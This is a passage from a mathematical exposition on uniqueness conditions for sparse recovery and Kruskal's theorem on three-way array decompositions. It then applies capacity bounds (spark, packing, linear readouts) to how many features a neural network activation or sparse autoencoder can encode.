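Chen and Huo proved that this condition is sufficient. Davies and Eldar (2010) proved in *Rank Awareness in Joint Sparse Recovery* that it is also necessary for a guarantee that covers all such collections.

Sufficiency follows from the dimension formula for V_S ∩ V_T. Suppose that the images have two different representations, with shared supports S and T of at most k positions each. Since r is at most k, the condition implies k < spark − 1, so the columns in S are independent, and so are those in T. If S and T together had fewer columns than the spark, all these columns would be independent and the two representations would be the same. S and T together therefore have at least as many columns as the spark, and their rank is at least spark − 1. All the images lie in V_S ∩ V_T, so

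r ≤ 2k − (spark − 1),

which contradicts the condition.

With r = 1, the condition is the half-spark bound. Each additional independent image raises the limit on k by one half. When r reaches k, the condition becomes k < spark − 1, the same limit as for almost-every uniqueness. The difference, as Davies and Eldar point out, is that an observer can check the rank of the images but cannot tell from a single y whether the unknown coefficients are exceptional.

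In the dictionary with spark 5 and k = 3, the condition requires r = 3. Two images are not enough, because both can lie on the same exceptional plane:

a0 + a2 + a4 = 4a1 − 5a2 + 4a3 and a0 + 2a2 + a4 = 4a1 − 4a2 + 4a3.

Both have the same alternative support. Adding a third image that is independent of them, such as a0 + a2 + 2a4, resolves the ambiguity because three independent coefficient vectors cannot lie in one plane.

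When r equals k, the images span all of V_S, and the search over supports also becomes unnecessary. A column outside S cannot lie in V_S, because together with the columns of S it would form a dependent set of at most k + 1 columns, fewer than the spark. The observer can therefore test each of the n columns separately and keep those that lie in the span of the images. This is the idea behind MUSIC, a method from array signal processing.

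The gain depends on variation among the coefficient vectors. Repeating the same measurement, or multiplying all its coefficients by a common factor, leaves r at 1. The vectors must also share a support, because k grows along with r if each new vector uses new columns.

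## Kruskal's theorem on three-way arrays

Joseph Kruskal needed his rank for a problem in which the dictionary itself is unknown. The data form a three-way array with entries x_ijl, such as the score of subject i on test j under treatment l. The aim is to write the array as a sum of R products:

x_ijl = a_i1 b_j1 c_l1 + … + a_iR b_jR c_lR.

The numbers a_i1 for all i form a vector a₁, and the vectors a₁, …, a_R are the columns of a matrix A. Matrices B and C collect the other two sets of vectors in the same way. In fluorescence spectroscopy, for example, chemists shine light of several wavelengths on several mixtures and record the light emitted at other wavelengths. Each substance contributes roughly one product: its concentration in each mixture, times how strongly it absorbs each incoming wavelength, times how strongly it emits each recorded wavelength. Chemists can therefore separate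 the substances by finding the products.

Two ambiguities always remain. The terms can come in any order, and doubling a₁ while halving b₁ leaves the first term unchanged. A decomposition is called essentially unique if these are the only ambiguities.

### Why a matrix is not enough

A matrix, or two-way array, has a decomposition X = ABᵀ = a₁b₁ᵀ + … + a_Rb_Rᵀ. As Sidiropoulos and Bro note, any invertible R × R matrix T gives another one, because (AT)(T⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ. With R = 2, for example,

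a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ = (a₁ + a₂)b₁ᵀ + a₂(b₂ − b₁)ᵀ.

A three-way array is a stack of matrices, called slices, one for each value of l. All slices combine the same products a_rb_rᵀ, with weights from the rows of C. Suppose that the weights are 1 and 1 in one slice and 2 and 3 in another. The new products above fit the slice with equal weights. With weights u and v, they add up to

ua₁b₁ᵀ + (u − v)a₂b₁ᵀ + va₂b₂ᵀ.

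To fit the other slice, u must be 2 and v must be 3. But if a₁ and a₂ are independent, and b₁ and b₂ are too, the middle term does not vanish for these values, so this way of mixing the factors fails.

### The condition on the Kruskal ranks

Let k_A, k_B and k_C be the Kruskal ranks of the three matrices. Kruskal proved in 1977 that if

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2,

the array has no decomposition with fewer than R terms, and its decomposition with R terms is essentially unique. Kruskal worked with real numbers. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, proves the theorem over any field.

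No Kruskal rank exceeds R, so the condition requires all three to be at least 2, which rules out parallel columns. If c₂ = sc₁, the first two terms sum to the outer product of the matrix a₁b₁ᵀ + sa₂b₂ᵀ with c₁. That matrix can be written as a sum of two rank-one matrices in other ways, so the decomposition is not unique.

The number of terms can exceed every dimension of the array, which Kruskal (1976) called surprising in *More Factors than Subjects, Tests and Treatments*. For example, let A, B and C all equal the 4 × 5 dictionary whose columns are (1, t, t², t³) for t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Its Kruskal rank is 4. Since 4 + 4 + 4 = 2 × 5 + 2, the resulting 4 × 4 × 4 array determines all five terms. Replacing C with Elad's matrix, which has the same rank but Kruskal rank 2, lowers the sum to 10, so the theorem no longer applies. If all three matrices have d rows and full spark, the condition allows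 R up to 3d/2 − 1, as the paper *Kruskal's theorem* notes.

### Proof by simultaneous diagonalisation

The theorem has a short proof when A and B have independent columns and no two columns of C are parallel. Then k_A = k_B = R and k_C ≥ 2, so the condition holds. Ten Berge and Sidiropoulos (2002), in *On uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC*, credit this case to Richard Harshman (1972). The argument below is a version of Rhodes's for real numbers.

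1. Adding up the slices with weights v gives A diag(v·c₁, …, v·c_R) Bᵀ, where diag stands for a diagonal matrix. Choose weights w for which no w·c_r is zero. This is possible because each column of C excludes only one hyperplane of weights. Call the resulting sum M. It has rank R, so no decomposition has fewer than R terms.
2. Let A′, B′ and C′ give another decomposition with R terms. The same weights must again produce M. Because M has rank R, the columns of A′ are independent and span the same space as those of A, and the same holds for B′ and B. In coordinates for these spaces, A, A′, B, B′ and M are all invertible R × R matrices.
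3. Let N be the sum of the slices with other weights v. Then NM⁻¹ = A diag((v·c₁)/(w·c₁), …, (v·c_R)/(w·c_R)) A⁻¹. Each column a_r is therefore an eigenvector of NM⁻¹, with eigenvalue (v·c_r)/(w·c_r).
4. The eigenvalues for r and s are equal only if v is perpendicular to c_r/(w·c_r) − c_s/(w·c_s). This vector is nonzero because c_r and c_s are not parallel, so some v makes all the eigenvalues different. Each eigenvector is then unique up to scaling.
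5. The columns of A′ are eigenvectors of the same matrix, so they agree with the columns of A up to order and scaling. Row r of A⁻¹M is (w·c_r)b_rᵀ, which fixes b_r up to scaling. The products a_rb_rᵀ are independent, so each slice determines its own weights and hence its row of C.

The proof also gives a way to compute the decomposition. Take a 2 × 2 × 2 array whose slices are X₁, with rows (2, 1) and (3, 2), and X₂, with rows (5, 3) and (8, 6). The matrix X₂X₁⁻¹ has rows (1, 1) and (−2, 4). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 3, with eigenvectors a₁ = (1, 1) and a₂ = (1, 2). Solving X₁ = a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ gives b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (1, 1), and the same vectors give X₂ = 2a₁b₁ᵀ + 3a₂b₂ᵀ.

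### The permutation lemma

When A or B has dependent columns, as in the example with five terms, there may be no weighted sum of slices with rank R, so the eigenvalue argument fails. Kruskal's general proof instead compares C with an alternative C′ using what he called the permutation lemma. Suppose that C has no zero column, and that every hyperplane through the origin that contains at least rank(C′) − 1 columns of C′ contains at least as many columns of C. Then C and C′ have the same columns up to order and scaling. *Kruskal's theorem* proves this by induction, from hyperplanes down to single directions.

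Sidiropoulos and Bro use the Kruskal ranks to check the lemma's assumption. Let v be perpendicular to such a hyperplane, and let p columns of C and q columns of C′ lie off it. Adding up the slices with weights v gives a matrix of rank at most q, because only q terms of the rival decomposition remain. The original decomposition gives a lower bound on the same rank, by Sylvester's inequality for the rank of a product:

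q ≥ min(p, k_A) + min(p, k_B) − p.

If p is at most the smaller of k_A and k_B, the right-hand side equals p. Then p ≤ q, as the lemma requires. If p is larger, the right-hand side is at least k_A + k_B − R, because p and both Kruskal ranks are at most R. But the hyperplane contains at least rank(C′) − 1 columns of C′, and the rank of C′ is at least k_C, so Kruskal's condition gives

q ≤ R − k_C + 1 ≤ k_A + k_B − R − 1.

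The two bounds contradict each other by exactly 1, so the argument would fail under any weaker condition. Exchanging the roles of the matrices proves the result for A and B.

Rhodes's general proof avoids the lemma. It multiplies A, B and C by matrices that send selected columns to zero, which leaves a smaller problem that diagonalisation can handle, and then proceeds by induction on R. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) gives a more geometric proof. It also shows that arrays with fewer terms cannot come arbitrarily close to an array that satisfies Kruskal's condition, although they can for some other three-way arrays.

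### One short of the condition

A sum of 2R + 1 is not enough. Let R = 3, let A have the columns e1, e2 and e3, and let B and C both have the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The Kruskal ranks are 3, 2 and 2, which add up to 7 instead of the required 8. Write [v] for the matrix vvᵀ and ⊗ for the product of a vector and a matrix that forms a three-way array. Since

[(1, 1)] = 2[(1, 0)] + 2[(0, 1)] − [(1, −1)],

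the array e1 ⊗ [(1, 0)] + e2 ⊗ [(0, 1)] + e3 ⊗ [(1, 1)] also equals

(e1 + 2e3) ⊗ [(1, 0)] + (e2 + 2e3) ⊗ [(0, 1)] − e3 ⊗ [(1, −1)].

Harm Derksen proved in 2013 that the inequality is sharp in general. According to *Identifiability for a class of symmetric tensors*, this means that no criterion based on Kruskal ranks alone can improve on Kruskal's. Lovitz and Petrov (2021) explain the construction in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*. For given Kruskal ranks, Derksen finds a circuit of k_A + k_B + k_C − 1 products that add up to zero. If their number is even, moving half of them to the other side of the equation gives two decompositions of the same array with no term in common. Each has R = (k_A + k_B + k_C − 1)/2 terms, so the Kruskal ranks add up to 2R + 1, provided that none of them exceeds R. The half-spark bound is sharp for a similar reason.

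### Ordinary ranks of subsets

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a Kruskal rank reflects only the worst set of columns. The worst sets for A, B and C may involve different terms. Lovitz and Petrov therefore use ordinary ranks and require, for every set S of at least two terms,

rank A_S + rank B_S + rank C_S ≥ 2|S| + 2,

where A_S contains the columns of A for the terms in S and |S| is the number of terms. They prove that the decomposition is then essentially unique. Kruskal's condition implies all these inequalities, because each rank is at least the smaller of |S| and the corresponding Kruskal rank.

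Consider four terms for which A has columns e1, e2, e3, e4, B has columns e1, e2, e1 + e2, e3, and C has columns e1, e2, e3, e1 + e2. The Kruskal ranks are 4, 2 and 2, so their sum is 8 and Kruskal's theorem, which requires 10, does not apply. The ordinary ranks are high enough:

| Terms in S | Rank of A_S | Rank of B_S | Rank of C_S | Sum | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
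| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Either other triple | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| All four | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

A direct calculation confirms uniqueness. Combining the matrices b_rc_rᵀ with weights t₁ to t₄ gives a matrix with rows (t₁, 0, t₃), (0, t₂, t₃) and (t₄, t₄, 0). It has rank 1 only if all its 2 × 2 determinants vanish, which requires all but one of the weights to be zero. Another decomposition with four terms would need four rank-1 matrices that span the same space, but the only rank-1 matrices in that space are multiples of the original four.

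The general proof rests on what Lovitz and Petrov call a splitting theorem. One consequence is that if a collection of products has at most

rank A + rank B + rank C − 2

members, where A, B and C contain the vectors of all the products in the collection, it splits into two groups whose spans meet only at zero. To apply this, subtract a rival decomposition with at most R terms from the original, which gives a collection of products that add up to zero. Whenever a group splits, each part must also add up to zero. Continue until no group splits further. If a group has p original terms and at most p rival ones, it has at most 2p members, so the condition on subsets would split it again if p were 2 or more. Such a group therefore consists of one original term and one equal rival term. No group can have more original terms than rival ones, and the rival has at most R terms in total, so every group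 is a matching pair.

Neither Kruskal's proof nor this one gives a fast way to find the terms. *An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem* (2024) described an efficient algorithm for Kruskal's case as still unknown, but proved a different uniqueness theorem that comes with one. For d × d × 4 arrays, that theorem covers up to 4d/3 terms, compared with d + 1 for Kruskal's. Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan (2026) then found a randomized algorithm for Kruskal's condition that runs in polynomial time as long as the smallest Kruskal rank stays bounded. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz--Petrov Generalization* (2026) extends polynomial-time decomposition to both conditions.

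### Products as a dictionary

If A and B are known, the products a_ib_iᵀ form a dictionary, and finding their weights is again a sparse recovery problem. Suppose that A and B have n columns each, none of them zero. Sidiropoulos and Bro prove that the Kruskal rank of the products is at least

min(k_A + k_B − 1, n).

Take a smallest dependent set of products, with s members. The dependence has the form A_S D B_Sᵀ = 0, where D is diagonal with no zeros on its diagonal. Sylvester's inequality gives

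0 ≥ min(s, k_A) + min(s, k_B) − s.

The right-hand side is at least 1 whenever s ≤ k_A + k_B − 1, so s must be at least k_A + k_B.

The half-spark bound therefore guarantees uniqueness for more active terms than A alone would allow. Let A and B both have the ten columns (1, t, t², t³) for t = 0, 1, …, 9. Each has Kruskal rank 4, which guarantees uniqueness up to k = 2. The products have Kruskal rank at least 7, which raises the guarantee to k = 3. The rank is exactly 7 because the 16 entries of each product include only seven distinct powers of t, from t⁰ to t⁶. The guarantee can be much higher for less regular products. If A and B are random with four rows and at least 16 columns, the products have Kruskal rank 16 with probability one, and the guarantee reaches k = 8. This is because some choice of unit vectors as columns of A and B turns any 16 products into the identity matrix, so the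 determinant of those products is not identically zero.

The higher limit requires observing the whole matrix A diag(x) Bᵀ, which contains more data than the single vector Ax. Each column of this matrix combines the same active columns of A, in proportions set by B.

The same lemma extends Kruskal's theorem to arrays with more indices. Sidiropoulos and Bro treat two factors of a four-way array as one, which gives the condition that the four Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2R + 3. If R = 3 and the Kruskal ranks are 2, 2, 2 and 3, their sum is 9, the minimum required. No three of these factors satisfy Kruskal's condition for three-way arrays, because their Kruskal ranks add up to at most 7 and the condition requires 8.

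When the dictionary is known, the Kruskal rank limits how many terms can be active. In Kruskal's theorem, the vectors in A, B and C must themselves be recovered, and all R terms may be active in every slice. Instead of sparsity, the theorem requires a third index along which the weights vary.

Lovitz and Petrov connect the two problems with a single inequality. For R products of three vectors and a number r from 0 to R, suppose that

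R + r ≤ k_A + k_B + k_C − 2.

Then if a linear combination of the given products can be written as a sum of at most r products of any vectors, it uses at most r of the given ones, and it has no other decomposition into at most r terms. For r = 0, this means the given products are linearly independent. For r = R, it gives Kruskal's theorem. For products of two vectors, the right-hand side becomes k_A + k_B − 1. Setting r = 0 then gives independence whenever R ≤ k_A + k_B − 1, as in Sidiropoulos and Bro's lemma. Setting r = R would require 2R ≤ k_A + k_B − 1, which is impossible because neither Kruskal rank exceeds R.

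## How many features a d-dimensional activation can encode

In exact arithmetic, the spark limits k, the number of features active in any one activation, but not n, the number of features that a network can represent. With a full-spark dictionary, the sparsest solution is unique for every activation when k is at most d/2, rounded down, and for almost every activation when k is at most d − 1. Neither limit depends on n, and full-spark dictionaries exist for every n. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could therefore have 2,048 features active at once without ambiguity, whether the dictionary contains ten thousand features or ten billion.

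This overstates the capacity of a real layer, because it assumes that the observer knows every digit of the activation.

### Full spark with nearly equal directions

When d = 2, a dictionary can contain 1,000 unit vectors at the angles 0, π/1000, 2π/1000, …, 999π/1000. The angles span less than π, so no two vectors are parallel. The dictionary therefore has spark 3, the maximum for two rows, and uniform uniqueness holds for k = 1. But neighbouring vectors are only 2 sin(π/2000), or about 0.003, apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, an error of 0.0016 can move the activation halfway to the next feature. Many networks compute in bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding alone can change an entry by up to 0.4 per cent, enough to confuse neighbouring features. With a million evenly spaced vectors, the spark is still 3, but the gap shrinks to about 0.000003.

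A more useful condition requires sets of columns to be independent by a margin. The lower isometry constant γ is the largest number for which

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every 2k-sparse v,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make a fixed positive γ part of their definition of a dictionary, along with columns of length 1. Uniqueness follows in one line. If two k-sparse vectors x and x′ have the same image, then ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖A(x − x′)‖/γ = 0.

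The constant γ is positive exactly when the spark exceeds 2k. If the null space contains a nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries, γ is zero. Otherwise, every set of 2k columns has a positive smallest singular value, which is the shortest length of any combination of those columns whose coefficient vector has length 1. There are finitely many such sets, so the smallest of these values is also positive. The half-spark bound therefore depends only on whether γ is zero, while the effect of noise depends on its size.

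Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010), in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*, prove how γ controls the error. Suppose that y = Ax + e, where x is k-sparse and the error e has length at most ε. Let x̂ be a sparsest vector whose image lies within ε of y. Since x itself meets this condition, x̂ has at most k nonzero entries, so x̂ − x has at most 2k. The images of x and x̂ are both within ε of y and hence within 2ε of each other. Therefore

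‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 2ε/γ.

This guarantee covers every k below half the spark. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov had proved stability only up to the coherence bound, which is often much lower. In Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten's example of a 500 by 1,000 matrix, the spark limit is 250 and the coherence limit is 11. They conclude that all unique sparse decompositions are stably recoverable, but the guarantee's practical value depends on γ.

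Two dictionaries with spark 5 can have very different values of γ. The columns a0 to a4, scaled to length 1, have γ ≈ 0.0032 for k = 2, so an error in y can grow by a factor of up to 630. The five unit vectors from the centre of a regular simplex in four dimensions to its corners have γ = 1/2, so the factor is at most 4. An invertible map and a rescaling turn the first dictionary into the second, preserving the spark but changing γ.

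A fixed γ also limits n. For two unit vectors at an acute angle θ, γ is √(1 − cos θ), so the 1,000 directions in the half-plane have γ ≈ 0.0022. If γ must be at least 1/2, n can be at most four. Four evenly spaced directions are 45 degrees apart and have γ ≈ 0.54, while five have γ ≈ 0.44.

### A packing bound

In higher dimensions, the limit on n comes from counting how many separated points fit into a ball. The argument needs a large collection of supports that overlap little. Foucart, Pajor and colleagues (2010), in *The Gelfand widths of ℓ_p-balls for 0&lt;p≤1*, prove that among n positions there are at least

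(n/4k)^(k/2)

sets of size k such that any two share fewer than k/2 positions. Their proof chooses sets one at a time. After each choice, it discards every set that shares k/2 or more positions with the chosen one, and it continues until none is left. Each round discards only a small fraction of all the sets of size k, so there must be many rounds. *Entropy numbers of finite-dimensional embeddings* (2018) describes the lemma as very well known in coding theory. For n = 10⁶ and k = 100, it gives about 10¹⁷⁰ sets.

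Let U be the smallest number for which ‖Av‖ ≤ U‖v‖ for every 2k-sparse v. The bound then follows in five steps.

1. For each support in the collection, take the vector with entries 1/√k on the support and zeros elsewhere. It has length 1.
2. Two of these vectors differ in more than k positions, because their supports share fewer than k/2. The distance between them is therefore greater than 1.
3. Their difference is 2k-sparse, so their images under A are more than γ apart. Balls of radius γ/2 around the images do not overlap.
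4. Every image has length at most U, so all these balls fit inside one ball of radius U + γ/2.
5. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the dth power of its radius. The number of small balls is therefore at most (1 + 2U/γ)ᵈ.

Comparing this with the number of supports and taking logarithms gives

d ≥ (k/2) ln(n/4k) / ln(1 + 2U/γ).

Solving for n gives n ≤ 4k(1 + 2U/γ)^(2d/k). For fixed γ and U, the number of features can grow exponentially with d but is no longer unlimited. If γ = 1/2 and U = 3/2, then 1 + 2U/γ = 7. With 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 active features, n can be at most about 23 million. With 100 active features, the limit is about 10⁷², more features than any network will have.

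The constants in this bound are weak. With the same γ and U, it exceeds the 2k rows needed for uniqueness only if n > 9,604k. For n = 10⁶ and k = 100, it gives d ≥ 201, just above 2k = 200. The bound is useful because its factor ln(n/4k) implies that the number of rows per active feature must grow with n.

The logarithm does not depend on this particular definition of stability. Foucart and colleagues consider any decoder, linear or not, whose total absolute error is at most C times the sum of the absolute values outside the k largest entries of x. If this holds for every x, sparse or not, their proof gives

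d ≥ (k/2) ln(n/4k) / ln(2C + 3).

Without this stability, exact recovery of k-sparse vectors is possible with only 2k rows, for example with a dictionary whose columns are successive powers of distinct numbers. Foucart and colleagues also recall that random Gaussian matrices achieve stability with high probability once d is at least a constant times k ln(en/k). The smallest d that allows stable recovery is therefore of order k ln(n/k).

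### Counting bits

Information theory gives another reason for the logarithm. An activation that identifies which k of n features are active must distinguish between all C(n, k) possible supports, which takes log₂ C(n, k) bits. For 100 features out of 10⁶, this is about 1,470 bits, excluding any bits for the strengths. Each active feature needs roughly log₂(n/k) bits plus a constant, so doubling n adds about one bit per active feature.

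In exact arithmetic, a single real number can hold infinitely many bits, so one dimension could hold all of these, but noise limits how many it can carry. By Shannon's formula, a dimension with Gaussian noise carries on average at most ½ log₂(1 + S) bits, where S is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If signal and noise have equal power, the limit is half a bit per dimension, so 1,470 bits need at least 2,940 dimensions.

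In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, specifying which 100 features are active takes 0.36 bits per dimension, which is possible even if the noise is somewhat stronger than the signal. With 2,048 active features, the half-spark limit, the support alone takes about 21,240 bits, or 5.2 per dimension. The signal must then have about 1,300 times the power of the noise, so a layer can reach this limit only if its activations are very precise.

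The bit count is a necessary condition, but it does not guarantee that any decoder can extract the features in practice. A network is also more limited than an outside observer in which decoders it can use.

### Reading a feature with one inner product

A linear readout estimates the coefficient of feature i as the inner product of the activation with a fixed vector bᵢ. This is what a neuron in the next layer computes before applying its activation function. Since y is the sum of the active features' directions aⱼ times their strengths xⱼ,

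bᵢ·y = xᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of xⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over the other active features j.

The first term should be close to xᵢ. The rest is interference.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers had often treated as equivalent. Linear representation means that y = Ax, and linear accessibility means that linear readouts can recover the entries of x. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions linear readouts need to recover every entry to within ε, for every k-sparse x with entries between −1 and 1. If nonlinear decoders are allowed, classical compressed sensing shows that order k log(n/k) dimensions are enough for ℓ1 minimisation to recover x exactly. For linear readouts, Garg and colleagues prove that order k² log n dimensions suffice and that order (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary. Both results treat ε as fixed and concern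 the best choice of feature directions and readouts.

The proof that k² log n is enough uses random directions. Each entry of A is set to 1/√d or −1/√d at random, and aᵢ serves as the readout for feature i. If all inner products between different columns are smaller than ε/k, then k active features cause interference of less than ε. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent random terms strays from its mean, shows that any given pair of columns violates this limit with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k²). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so some choice of signs satisfies the limit for every pair once d is at least 4k² ln(n)/ε².

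The lower bound is harder to prove, because the readouts need not point in the same directions as the features. In one construction from the paper, linear readouts work even though all feature directions have cosines near 0.9 with each other and each readout has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own feature's direction. Showing that some feature directions must be close together therefore does not prove the bound. Garg and colleagues instead study the n × n matrix with entries bᵢ·aⱼ. Its rank is at most d, because all the vectors have d entries. Its diagonal entries lie within ε of 1, because a feature active alone with strength 1 must give a reading near 1.

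1. Call an off-diagonal entry large if its absolute value exceeds ε/k. No row can contain 2k large entries. If one did, at least k of them would have the same sign, and activating those k features together would cause interference greater than ε.
2. A theorem of Noga Alon states that a matrix close to the identity must have high rank. If an r × r matrix has ones on the diagonal and all other entries are smaller than η in absolute value, its rank is at least of order log(r)/(η² log(1/η)), provided that η lies between 1/√r and 1/2.
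3. Apply this to every set of r features, with η about ε/k. If d is smaller than the rank in Alon's theorem, each such set contains two features with a large entry between them.
4. Draw a graph with one vertex for each feature, and join two vertices if there is a large entry between them. By step 3, every set of r vertices contains an edge. Turán's theorem, which limits how many edges a graph can have without containing a large complete subgraph, then implies that this graph has at least n²/2r − n/2 edges.
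5. Some row therefore has at least n/2r − 1/2 large entries. For r = n/(4k + 1), this is exactly 2k, which contradicts step 1.

So d must be at least of the order in step 2, which is (k²/log k) log(n/k) for this choice of r and η.

Garg and colleagues extend the bound to features that are either on or off, with a readout that only has to exceed a threshold when its feature is on. These features still need the same order of dimensions if k is below √n. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not reduce this requirement, because such a function preserves the order of the readings. The bound therefore covers encoders that apply one matrix, add a bias and replace negative results with zero. It does not directly cover encoders that keep the k largest readings, because their threshold changes with the activation.

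### Typical supports

The factor k² comes from the worst case, in which the interference from all the active features has the same sign. Inner products between random unit vectors are typically about 1/√d in size. If k of them have the same sign, their sum is about k/√d in size, and keeping it below a fixed ε requires d of order k². If their signs are random, they partly cancel and the sum is about √(k/d), so d only needs to be of order k.

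Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a theorem. Fix a support of size k before choosing the dictionary, draw the n feature directions independently and uniformly from the unit sphere, and let the strengths be any numbers between −1 and 1 that do not depend on the directions. If aᵢ is the readout for feature i and

d ≥ 2k ln(2n/δ) / ((1 − α)²ε²),

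then the interference stays below (1 − α)ε for all n features with probability at least 1 − δ. The remaining αε is a reserve for noise. For fixed α, δ and ε, the required number of dimensions is of order k log n.

This guarantee covers one support at a time. If all strengths equal 1, for example, it implies that the expected share of supports that fail for a random dictionary is at most δ. But a small share of an enormous number of supports is still many failures, and an adversary who knows the dictionary can look for them. The two results are compatible because Garg and colleagues' bound allows no failures.

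Both guarantees are modest when their constants are made explicit. Take d = 4,096, n = 10⁶ and ε = 1/2, which is accurate enough to distinguish strength 1 from strength 0. Without noise, Vompa's condition with δ = 0.01 allows 26 active features, while the random construction whose guarantee holds for every support allows 4.

Vompa tested how closely a Gaussian approximation predicts the failure rate. The tests covered k from 2 to 24, n from 512 to 4,096, d from 64 to 512 and error limits from 0.1 to 0.9, with 40,000 trials for each combination. Each trial activated k random features at equal strength without noise. The comparison includes only settings with at least 100 failures, which limits it to failure rates of 0.25 per cent or more. As failures became rarer, the predicted rate approached the measured one. Results were similar whether the dictionary entries were random signs, Gaussian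 or Laplace-distributed. The tests support the scaling for random directions, but Vompa acknowledges that the directions of a language model's features need not be uniformly distributed.

### The limits for 4,096 dimensions

The table compares the conditions for d = 4,096, using natural logarithms and setting every unknown or adjustable constant to one. The results show how the conditions scale and are not capacities of an actual layer.

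| Condition | Type of guarantee | Largest k for n = 10⁶ | Largest k for n = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| k ≤ d/2 | Exact arithmetic, every support | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| k ln(n/k) ≤ d | Stable nonlinear decoding, every support | 545 | 270 |
| k ln n ≤ d | Linear readout, typical support, random directions | 296 | 197 |
| k² ln n ≤ d | Linear readout, every support | 17 | 14 |

For a million features, requiring stability reduces the limit on k by a factor of nearly four, and requiring linear readouts for every support reduces it by a further factor of about 30. Multiplying n by 1,000 has a much smaller effect, halving the second limit and lowering the last from 17 to 14. The last row uses the number of dimensions that suffices for linear readouts. Using the number that Garg and colleagues prove necessary would raise the limit from 17 to 38, so with constants of one the true limit lies between 17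 and 38.

### The sizes of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders give a practical comparison because their designers choose both the number of columns (the width) and the number of active columns. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's suite of autoencoders for seven of its language models, keeps 50 or 100 columns active for each activation. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets an average of 80 or 160, since its autoencoders use a learned threshold for each column and the number of active columns varies between inputs. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on the outputs of two text-embedding models, with widths from 512 to 131,072 and between 32 and 128 active columns.

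The next table lists some of the larger dictionaries, with the two quantities that should be below d if all constants are one.

| Source | d | n | k | k ln(n/k) | k² ln n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope* | 2,048 | 131,072 | 100 | 718 | 117,800 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 | 359 | 27,700 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 4,096 | 65,536 | 100 | 649 | 110,900 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 5,120 | 81,920 | 100 | 671 | 113,100 |
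| He and colleagues | 4,096 | 65,536 | 160 | 962 | 283,900 |
| Peng and colleagues | 3,072 and 4,096 | 131,072 | 128 | 887 | 193,100 |

In every row, k is less than 5 per cent of d, so the half-spark bound would hold easily if the dictionaries had full spark. The condition for stable nonlinear decoding also holds, with k ln(n/k) between 9 and 35 per cent of d. The condition for linear readouts that work on every support fails by a factor of 7 to 69. He and colleagues also list widths of up to 256K for Gemma Scope 2, a suite for Google's Gemma 3 models. A larger width changes these results little because n enters only through its logarithm.

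These counts are design choices. With k = 100, the autoencoder uses 100 columns whether the network had 30 features active or 3,000, and the width does not measure how many features the network has. The table therefore shows which guarantees could apply to such dictionaries, not how close the networks come to their capacity.

When the last condition fails, many inactive features can appear active. Suppose the feature directions are random, d = 4,096, n = 65,536, and 100 features are active with strength 1. The interference on each readout then has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.156, so a threshold of 1/2 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero. By the Gaussian approximation, about 45 inactive features exceed the threshold by chance, along with nearly all of the 100 active ones, so almost a third of the features above it are inactive.

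A nonlinear decoder can remove such errors by using the features it has already found to explain part of the activation. Matching pursuit, for example, repeatedly selects the column that best fits what remains of the activation and subtracts its contribution. Vompa compared three encoders on activations from the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, each with 32 active columns and a width of 4d. One selected the largest readings in a single step, one refined that selection over several rounds, and one used matching pursuit.

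With the same number of active columns, a nonlinear encoder can reconstruct activations better than a single-step one, but the gain depends on the method and the model. On CLIP, the single-step encoder explained 70.0 per cent of the variance, 16 rounds of refinement raised this to 75.8 per cent, and matching pursuit reached 76.2 per cent. On Qwen3-4B all three explained about 99.9 per cent, so Vompa also measured how much the language model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the activation. The loss rose by 0.100 with the single-step encoder, 0.041 with matching pursuit and 0.132 after 16 rounds of refinement. Vompa attributes the difference to a few active features in the language model being far stronger than the rest, which suits matching pursuit because it subtracts the strongest feature first.

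## Whether the theorem's premises hold for a network's features

The capacity limits for an activation assume that the dictionary has few linear relations, that each activation is an exact sum of at most k feature directions, and that the observer knows the dictionary. Probably none of these assumptions holds exactly for a trained network. How much this matters depends largely on which features are active together.

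### Linear relations among feature directions

A single linear dependence among a few columns lowers the spark of the whole dictionary, even if the other columns are in general position. Research on neural networks has found several candidates for such a dependence.

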